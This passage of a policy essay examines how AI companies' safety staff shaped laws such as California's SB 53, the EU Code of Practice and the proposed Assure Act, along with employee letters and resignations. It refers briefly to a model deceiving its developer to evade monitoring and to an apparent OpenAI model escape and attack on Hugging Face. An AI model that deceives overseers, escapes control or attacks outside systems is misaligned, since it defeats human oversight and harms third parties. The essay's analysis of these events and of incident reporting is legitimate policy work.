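By September 2025, SB 53 closely resembled what Anthropic had asked for a year earlier, but without liability, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. The final law was therefore weaker than the one that the developer most open to regulation had offered to accept. It does penalise large developers that break their own safety plans, which partly provides the stronger incentives Amodei wanted, but the penalty does little to constrain a company whose plan is weak.

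Legislators also narrowed the list of reportable incidents. The July text would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, but the final law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. The July text also covered any model that deceived its developer to evade monitoring, except in tests designed to provoke this. Legislators later added that the deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. That condition was probably the hardest to meet when the state had to decide whether OpenAI should have reported the Hugging Face incident, so the addition, which few people noticed in 2025, may have decided the law's first big case.

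Another amendment withheld companies' assessments of their internal use of models from the public, and the state now receives only confidential summaries. One change that did not favour industry lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, after Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan questioned the higher figure in a hearing.

The committee's September analysis says the bill had been narrowed to address opponents' concerns. Wiener's spokesperson told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Anthropic provided technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, an industry association. When the newspaper asked who was responsible for particular edits, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer".

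Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the last major amendments. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In its letter to legislators, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed, and that without a law, companies might feel growing pressure to "dial back" their safety programmes to compete. One would expect this position from a company that already pays for a safety team and worries about rivals that don't.

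The main trade associations (the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association) still wanted more changes. They objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, asked for 60 days to fix violations, and said existing law already protected whistleblowers. In the part of their letter that the committee quoted, they did not claim that companies' safety teams were enough. They even complained that the bill left out small developers of powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. The working group had raised the same problem, but the complaint was also clearly useful to an industry that wanted a weaker law.

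OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 without naming SB 53. According to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, OpenAI asked California to treat a company as complying with state rules if it met federal or European standards. The United States had no binding federal standards for frontier models, so this would have let a voluntary federal arrangement substitute for a state law. Legislators accepted a much narrower version, which lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise a federal rule on incidents if it is at least as strict as California's.

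The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 and the Senate passed it 29 to 8. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that Newsom, who had vetoed the tougher bill a year earlier, called this one a blueprint for other states.

### The European Code

The EU was writing its Code of Practice during the same months and also borrowed from the companies. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but gives little detail on how. Independent experts drafted the details between late 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants and separate workshops for the developers. The code's safety chapter requires a framework that closely resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI had been publishing since 2023.

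The drafters then went further than most companies had, particularly on independent testing. They were in a stronger position than Wiener because the AI Act was already law. Developers could argue about how to comply, but defeating the Code wouldn't remove the obligation. In California, companies could hope for another veto. Rules modeled on company practice are less likely to stop at what companies already do once companies have lost the argument over whether to have a law.

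OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, though Google warned that it could slow AI in Europe. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach.

The strength of a company's safety staff seems not to have reliably predicted whether it would sign. Meta had a published safety framework but did not sign, while xAI signed the chapter that requires the most from a safety team, though reviewers later found no evidence that it had a meaningful one.

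### OpenAI asks for more

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to require better cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The following month, it supported two new Californian laws on AI auditors and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

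Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the August proposals could build a regulatory "moat" around OpenAI. New rules would require more staff, monitoring software and committees, which a small developer might not be able to afford. OpenAI had made the same argument a year earlier, when it was asking for fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Kimura also thought the protections might be needed.

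The barrier to new competitors would be fairly small if the new duties applied only to companies that already have the heaviest duties under SB 53. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would be exempt. The rules would matter more to OpenAI's large rivals and to a young company approaching $500 million in revenue. OpenAI had already paid for better monitoring and security, and a law would make its competitors bear similar costs. DuPont had a comparable interest in a treaty against CFCs, and that treaty was still a good idea.

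OpenAI's change of position is some evidence that voluntary safety work can lead a company to want a mandate. But the change followed an embarrassing accident, and asking for regulation is an easy way to look responsible. OpenAI's reaction to a specific bill with real enforcement powers would be more informative than its August request, which it made in a LinkedIn post.

### Money and preemption

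Most company money has gone to opponents of strict AI legislation. *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* reports that Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz pledged up to $200 million to two super PACs, political groups that can spend without limit on elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally backed one of these groups. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. A legislator considering a strict bill therefore has to weigh campaign spending as well as companies' letters, which makes the safety teams' influence harder to isolate.

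The companies that dislike state laws have also looked to the federal government. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and the White House has since pursued preemption by other means. The effect on safety teams would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress required the monitoring that OpenAI wants, the teams would have more work and more authority. If it copied SB 53's disclosure duties and forbade states to add anything, it could freeze legal requirements at roughly the level of company practice in 2025. If it blocked state laws without replacing them, the country would again rely on companies' voluntary safety work.

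### The Assure Act

Californian legislators questioned AI executives in October 2026 and called for broader safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). On December 7, Bauer-Kahan introduced the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act, or Assure Act, which would place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers. Earlier outside testers had mostly entered at a company's invitation and on its terms.

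According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. They would have to report incidents, defined to include cases like the attack on Hugging Face, within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident. The strictest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so a rich developer with little revenue would no longer escape them.

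Bauer-Kahan argues for the bill on the grounds that much of what the public knows about the year's incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports, and that accountability can't depend on their willingness to share. Legislators would have known much less about what to regulate if OpenAI's staff had not investigated the escape and OpenAI had not published what they found. Voluntary disclosure seems to have increased the demand for law, and an executive at another company might conclude that it is safer to disclose less.

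The embedded evaluators would still need the internal teams, as outside auditors do. But they could give safety staff an ally the company can't fire, rather like the federal inspectors who work at every American nuclear plant.

State senators introduced other bills on the same day, including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). SB 1047 had included a shutdown requirement two years earlier, and SB 53 had left it out.

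### A way in or a ceiling

The history of SB 53 supports two different accounts. In one, the companies' safety work made a law possible, because Wiener could point to working examples and Anthropic could testify that the burden was reasonable. In the other, that work limited what the law could require, and legislators dropped requirements that went beyond what the companies were already doing.

The votes complicate the first account. The legislature also passed the tougher SB 1047, which Wiener had likewise described as codifying voluntary commitments. The Senate vote was 29 to 9, almost the same margin as for SB 53. Removing the audits, the board and the larger fines gained Wiener hardly any votes in the Senate, but it may have gained the governor's signature. Newsom now had a version based on existing practice that he could sign, but other things had also changed. He had commissioned a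 report that recommended this approach, and Congress had shown no sign of acting.

Outside California, the best evidence for the second account comes from New York. The state's legislature had passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the text with the weaker wording of California's law, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators negotiated from that wording and got some stronger measures back in, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

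If SB 53 set a ceiling, though, it has not held everywhere. Illinois has since required the yearly audits that California dropped, and the Assure Act would go further than SB 1047 on outside access. The idea of a ceiling fits the year after September 2025 better than the end of 2026. But California has not yet passed any of the December bills, and the accidents of 2026 probably did more to revive them than a year of published safety frameworks did.

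It is hard to tell how companies' safety teams affected legislation because nobody has observed the same legislature without them. Without company frameworks to copy in 2024, Wiener might have proposed a licensing system, which could have been stricter or died in committee. Comparing companies doesn't solve this, because their businesses also differ. Anthropic supported SB 53 and has a well-known safety team, but it also sells access to models that it keeps on its own servers, whereas Meta had long given its models away and had commercial reasons to fear rules on open release. The people who negotiated SB 53's amendments between late August and September 5, 2025 could say the most about how companies' safety work affected the bill, but so far none of them has publicly explained who asked for what.

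## What safety staff have said and done about regulation

AI company employees who speak publicly about regulation mostly ask for more of it. In 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees backed California's SB 1047, which several of their employers opposed. In 2026, more than a thousand signed a letter that OpenAI had helped to word. The letter did not mention any bill, while people who had just quit made more specific demands. The 2026 warnings attracted a great deal of attention, but by early December Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI.

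### Two letters in 2024

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" letter. They asked AI companies, not governments, for four promises: to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risk, to support open criticism, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

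The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal. SB 53 later filled part of that gap for covered employees. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

That September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, which he later vetoed. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Lobbyists were telling the governor that the bill's demands were unrealistic, so it was useful for him to hear otherwise from people who knew the work. Some signatories were contradicting their own employers.

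### A thousand signatures and no bill

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The letter warned that AI systems might soon speed up their own development beyond anyone's ability to control them. It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing that development. One such tool might let rival companies or countries check that nobody is secretly continuing a large training run.

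A copy of the signatory list from that day lists 1,134 people (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Company leaders also supported the letter. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

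The letter's signatories weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause", only the option of one (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some wanted more, including Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in a comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive.

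This request is easy to sign but too broad for a legislator to vote on. The signatories were clearer about why they wanted government help, writing that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In effect, more than a thousand people in the industry, including some who run it, said that voluntary restraint by single companies would not be enough.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied: "It is their company. They could just stop." That is a fair challenge to Amodei, but not to an evaluator who has no say over training runs. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The letter's request for an international effort partly answers his question, but the letter doesn't explain how to get China to agree.

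The letter's effect is hard to judge. Congressman Ted Lieu linked it to a bill for an AI "kill switch". According to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AI Safety Newsletter*), the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI by late September, and six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House by mid-October. Both steps fit the letter's request, but by then governments had plenty of other reasons to act.

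### Three people who quit

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 with a series of posts on X. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart. Anthropic's staff understood them, he said, but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would be as careful.

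SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) notes that Coxon was on the pretraining team, so his job was to help make models more capable, not to research safety. He had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His testimony is therefore better evidence about the mood at the two companies than about any particular failure.

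Joe Benton is a better witness on safety work, having left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Coxon's resignation prompted Benton to explain the move sooner than planned, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Benton wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

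Benton asked for four things:

- more disclosure of how fast models are improving, and of how close companies are to AI that improves itself
- stricter reporting of safety incidents and near misses
- safety frameworks that meet minimum standards
- independent assessments of whether companies meet those standards

Most of this goes beyond SB 53. Benton has an interest in the last item, since METR carries out assessments of this kind. But Benton probably isn't motivated by money, having left one of the world's most valuable start-ups for a non-profit.

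Benton also pointed out that companies could face antitrust liability if they agreed to slow down together. A law would make this voluntary restraint possible rather than replace it, because only the government can promise not to prosecute companies for cooperating.

David Robinson left OpenAI in October after three and a half years. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him objecting that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable.

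Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and enough layers of backup that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

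The News International took Robinson to be saying that the problem was OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), by the journalist Josh Marshall, summarised his argument as a call for government regulation like that for nuclear power or aviation. The two readings are compatible, because nuclear operators became more careful under a regulator that could close their plants. Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, yet he did not think the company was careful enough. Publishing such reports is a main requirement of SB 53.

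### The colleagues who agreed

Resignations like Coxon's had happened before. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safety team in February 2026, warning that the "world is in peril", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026).

This time, people who still worked at the company publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. In the same post, he said that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (post quoted in Antonin, 2026, *Good people refuse to do bad things*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal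 capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

Amodei did not disown them either. He said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The blog post also counts 169 million views of Coxon's thread by September 13, 28 times as many as Leike's. A view on X may mean only that a post appeared on someone's screen. But *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) also reported that dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere had called for new safety rules.

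The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) argues that Coxon, unlike earlier critics, made a difference because Hubinger confirmed the claims within hours. It credits the episode with bringing Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune together with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block dangerous models. Cruz had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI.

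This probably gives the resignation too much credit. The article appeared four days after Coxon's first post, and senators rarely agree on a bill like that so quickly, so the negotiations had presumably started earlier. Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of the month. The timing also makes it hard to isolate Hubinger's influence. Leike had no Hugging Face attack to point to, and Coxon was criticising the company with the best reputation for safety. Confirmation from inside probably helped, but nobody can say how much.

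### Whether to leave

Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning, went further in October and asked safety-minded researchers to quit the frontier companies. In *Bengio* (2026), an open letter to "the researchers I trained", he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Safety work can also serve that goal. For example, Claude Fable's filters let Anthropic sell a powerful model to everyone.

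Bengio said that he had ignored colleagues' warnings for years because he needed to believe his own work was harmless, and that he suspected others were doing the same. He also quoted Coxon's description of people at the companies who "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible, even if they think the whole race may spiral out of control. He suggested that they join organisations without shareholders, such as LawZero, so he was also recruiting for a non-profit he had founded, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

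Bengio conceded that there are reasons to stay, "not least" that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. They may also influence decisions. Constantin reports that in the week Robinson left, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new version of Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests. Somebody inside OpenAI had to design those tests, run them and report a result that executives can't have wanted, though it isn't public how hard anyone had to argue.

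No employee of a frontier company appears to have published a direct reply to Bengio, but some had explained their reasons earlier. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Benton described former colleagues who feel trapped because they think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he left a charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's models. Few jobs outside the companies offer such direct influence over how a model behaves.

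The worry about being replaced is most convincing when only one person leaves. The company can replace one evaluator with someone slightly less good or slightly less worried, but if fifty leave together, it may not be able to test its next model properly. A company that has signed the European Code would also struggle to provide the qualified testers the Code requires. But Bengio can't arrange for everyone to leave at once. The most worried people are the most likely to listen to him, so the staff who remain to advise executives and answer regulators' questions could become more complacent on average.

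Bengio also doubted that governments would regulate enough in time. If he is right, company staff will for now be among the few people able to stop a dangerous model, which is a reason for at least some of them to stay. His advice makes more sense for people who think they have little influence inside, or who could help build the outside capacity that a good law would need. Benton's move to METR, for example, adds much more to a small evaluator than it takes from Anthropic, if companies or the law give METR enough access.

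The events of September suggest that it helps to have some safety staff who have left their companies and others who have stayed. Coxon's exit drew attention and removed the suspicion that he was promoting his employer. Hubinger could say that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe" in the danger because he was still one of them. The public would have learned less if both had stayed silent in their jobs, or if both had left a year earlier.

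### Whether insiders reassure lawmakers

Hardly any of the prominent public statements by safety staff tell lawmakers that things are under control, as one would expect some to do if the presence of such staff weakened the case for a law. The closest they come is praising colleagues. Hubinger vouched for Anthropic's effort, and Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices", but both then said that this was not enough. A legislator who believes them should conclude that replacing the people wouldn't fix the problem, which favours changing the rules they work under.

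Safety staff may reassure lawmakers more in private than in public. A company can bring a respected researcher to a meeting with a senator, and the researcher can truthfully describe months of careful testing without offering an opinion on any bill. Most such meetings have no public record.

### What employees can't say

Employees have a financial reason to be careful about what they say about their company. Under OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the "right to warn" letter, refused to agree, though this could have cost him $2 million. OpenAI dropped those terms after the press reported them, but the essayist Gwern wrote that as of July 2025 the company could still stop former employees from selling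 their shares.

The sums are now larger. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Suppose an evaluator has shares worth $5 million and thinks a strict law would reduce the company's value by a tenth. The evaluator would expect to lose $500,000 if the law passed. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there vested. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still has shares in OpenAI.

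Even people who agree with their employer can be reluctant to give their names. "Pacing the Frontier" was about as safe a letter as an employee could sign, yet 267 of its 1,134 initial signatories, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Some worked for companies that had not endorsed it, and others may have feared online abuse more than they feared their managers.

However, Hubinger and Marks said publicly that their industry might cause human extinction, and neither appears to have lost his job for it. Companies seem to mind general warnings much less than specific disclosures. On October 1, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers who had "mishandled sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They worked on safety and had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation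 (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal).

The information isn't publicly known, so we can't say whether the public would have benefited from it. OpenAI has good reasons to protect some secrets, such as security flaws that an attacker could use. But the dismissals will probably make other employees more careful about talking to outside experts, and SB 53 protects reports to the authorities, not to a non-profit.

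Public statements by safety staff can strengthen the general case for a law without giving a regulator much of the specific information it most needs to enforce one. A researcher's public estimate that the risk of extinction is above 10 percent doesn't help a regulator decide whether a particular safeguard works. A statement such as "our test for deception missed three cases in May" would be far more useful, but the researcher who made it would run a much greater risk of being fired.

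### The charge of marketing

Some critics don't believe the warnings. They say that companies call their products powerful enough to end the world to advertise them, or because they want rules that only large companies can afford to follow. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier", the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

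Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, calls these theories "clearly false" and gives three reasons. One is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Hubinger's estimate is not unusual, though it covered a single decade.

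Alexander also shows that company leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and in a 2017 interview he worried that companies would neglect safety in an arms race. Finally, Alexander argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb", and telling customers and regulators that your own product might kill them would indeed be an odd way to sell it.

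Some of Alexander's evidence is weaker than the rest. He describes Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton says he left Google in 2023 to speak out. Overall, though, Alexander makes a convincing case that the fear is sincere. The theory that it is marketing is especially weak for people like Kokotajlo and Coxon, who risked or gave up money to speak.

A company can honestly fear catastrophe and still favour a law that suits it, so its sincerity doesn't settle whether a proposal is fair or wise. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. Mowshowitz takes the risk of catastrophe very seriously and wasn't accusing Anthropic of inventing it. Legislators can reasonably believe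 safety staff about the risk and still be suspicious of the company's bill.

The marketing charge may also explain why some messengers persuade sceptics better than others, since an insider who changed his mind on the job is harder to dismiss than one who arrived already convinced. Marshall distrusts much of the community that worries about AI wiping out humanity, but he found Robinson worth listening to because Robinson came from outside it and was something of a sceptic himself when he joined OpenAI in 2023. After three years there, Robinson could no longer rule out that the people warning of catastrophe were right.

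### The people who say nothing

Those who speak publicly are not a representative sample of safety staff. People who are alarmed have more reason to speak than people who think their company is doing fine, and several of those who have spoken were never safety staff. The 1,134 signatures can't show what share of safety teams want a law, because the letter was also open to other employees and did not endorse a bill.

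Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, of whom 20 want a strict law and 80 don't. If a quarter of the first group and one in twenty of the second speak publicly, the public hears from five people who want the law and four who don't. A newspaper could accurately report that most of those who had spoken wanted it. Owning company shares and fearing dismissal could instead make support look lower than it is, by silencing people who would support a law if it were safe to say so.

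An anonymous survey of all safety team members, run by an outside body, would be much better evidence than open letters. It could ask whether managers had overruled a safety recommendation in the past year, whether staff had enough time for the last set of tests, and which legal duties would have made their work easier. Boeing's 2016 survey of its certification staff shows that such surveys can be revealing, but the public learned the results only after two planes had crashed.
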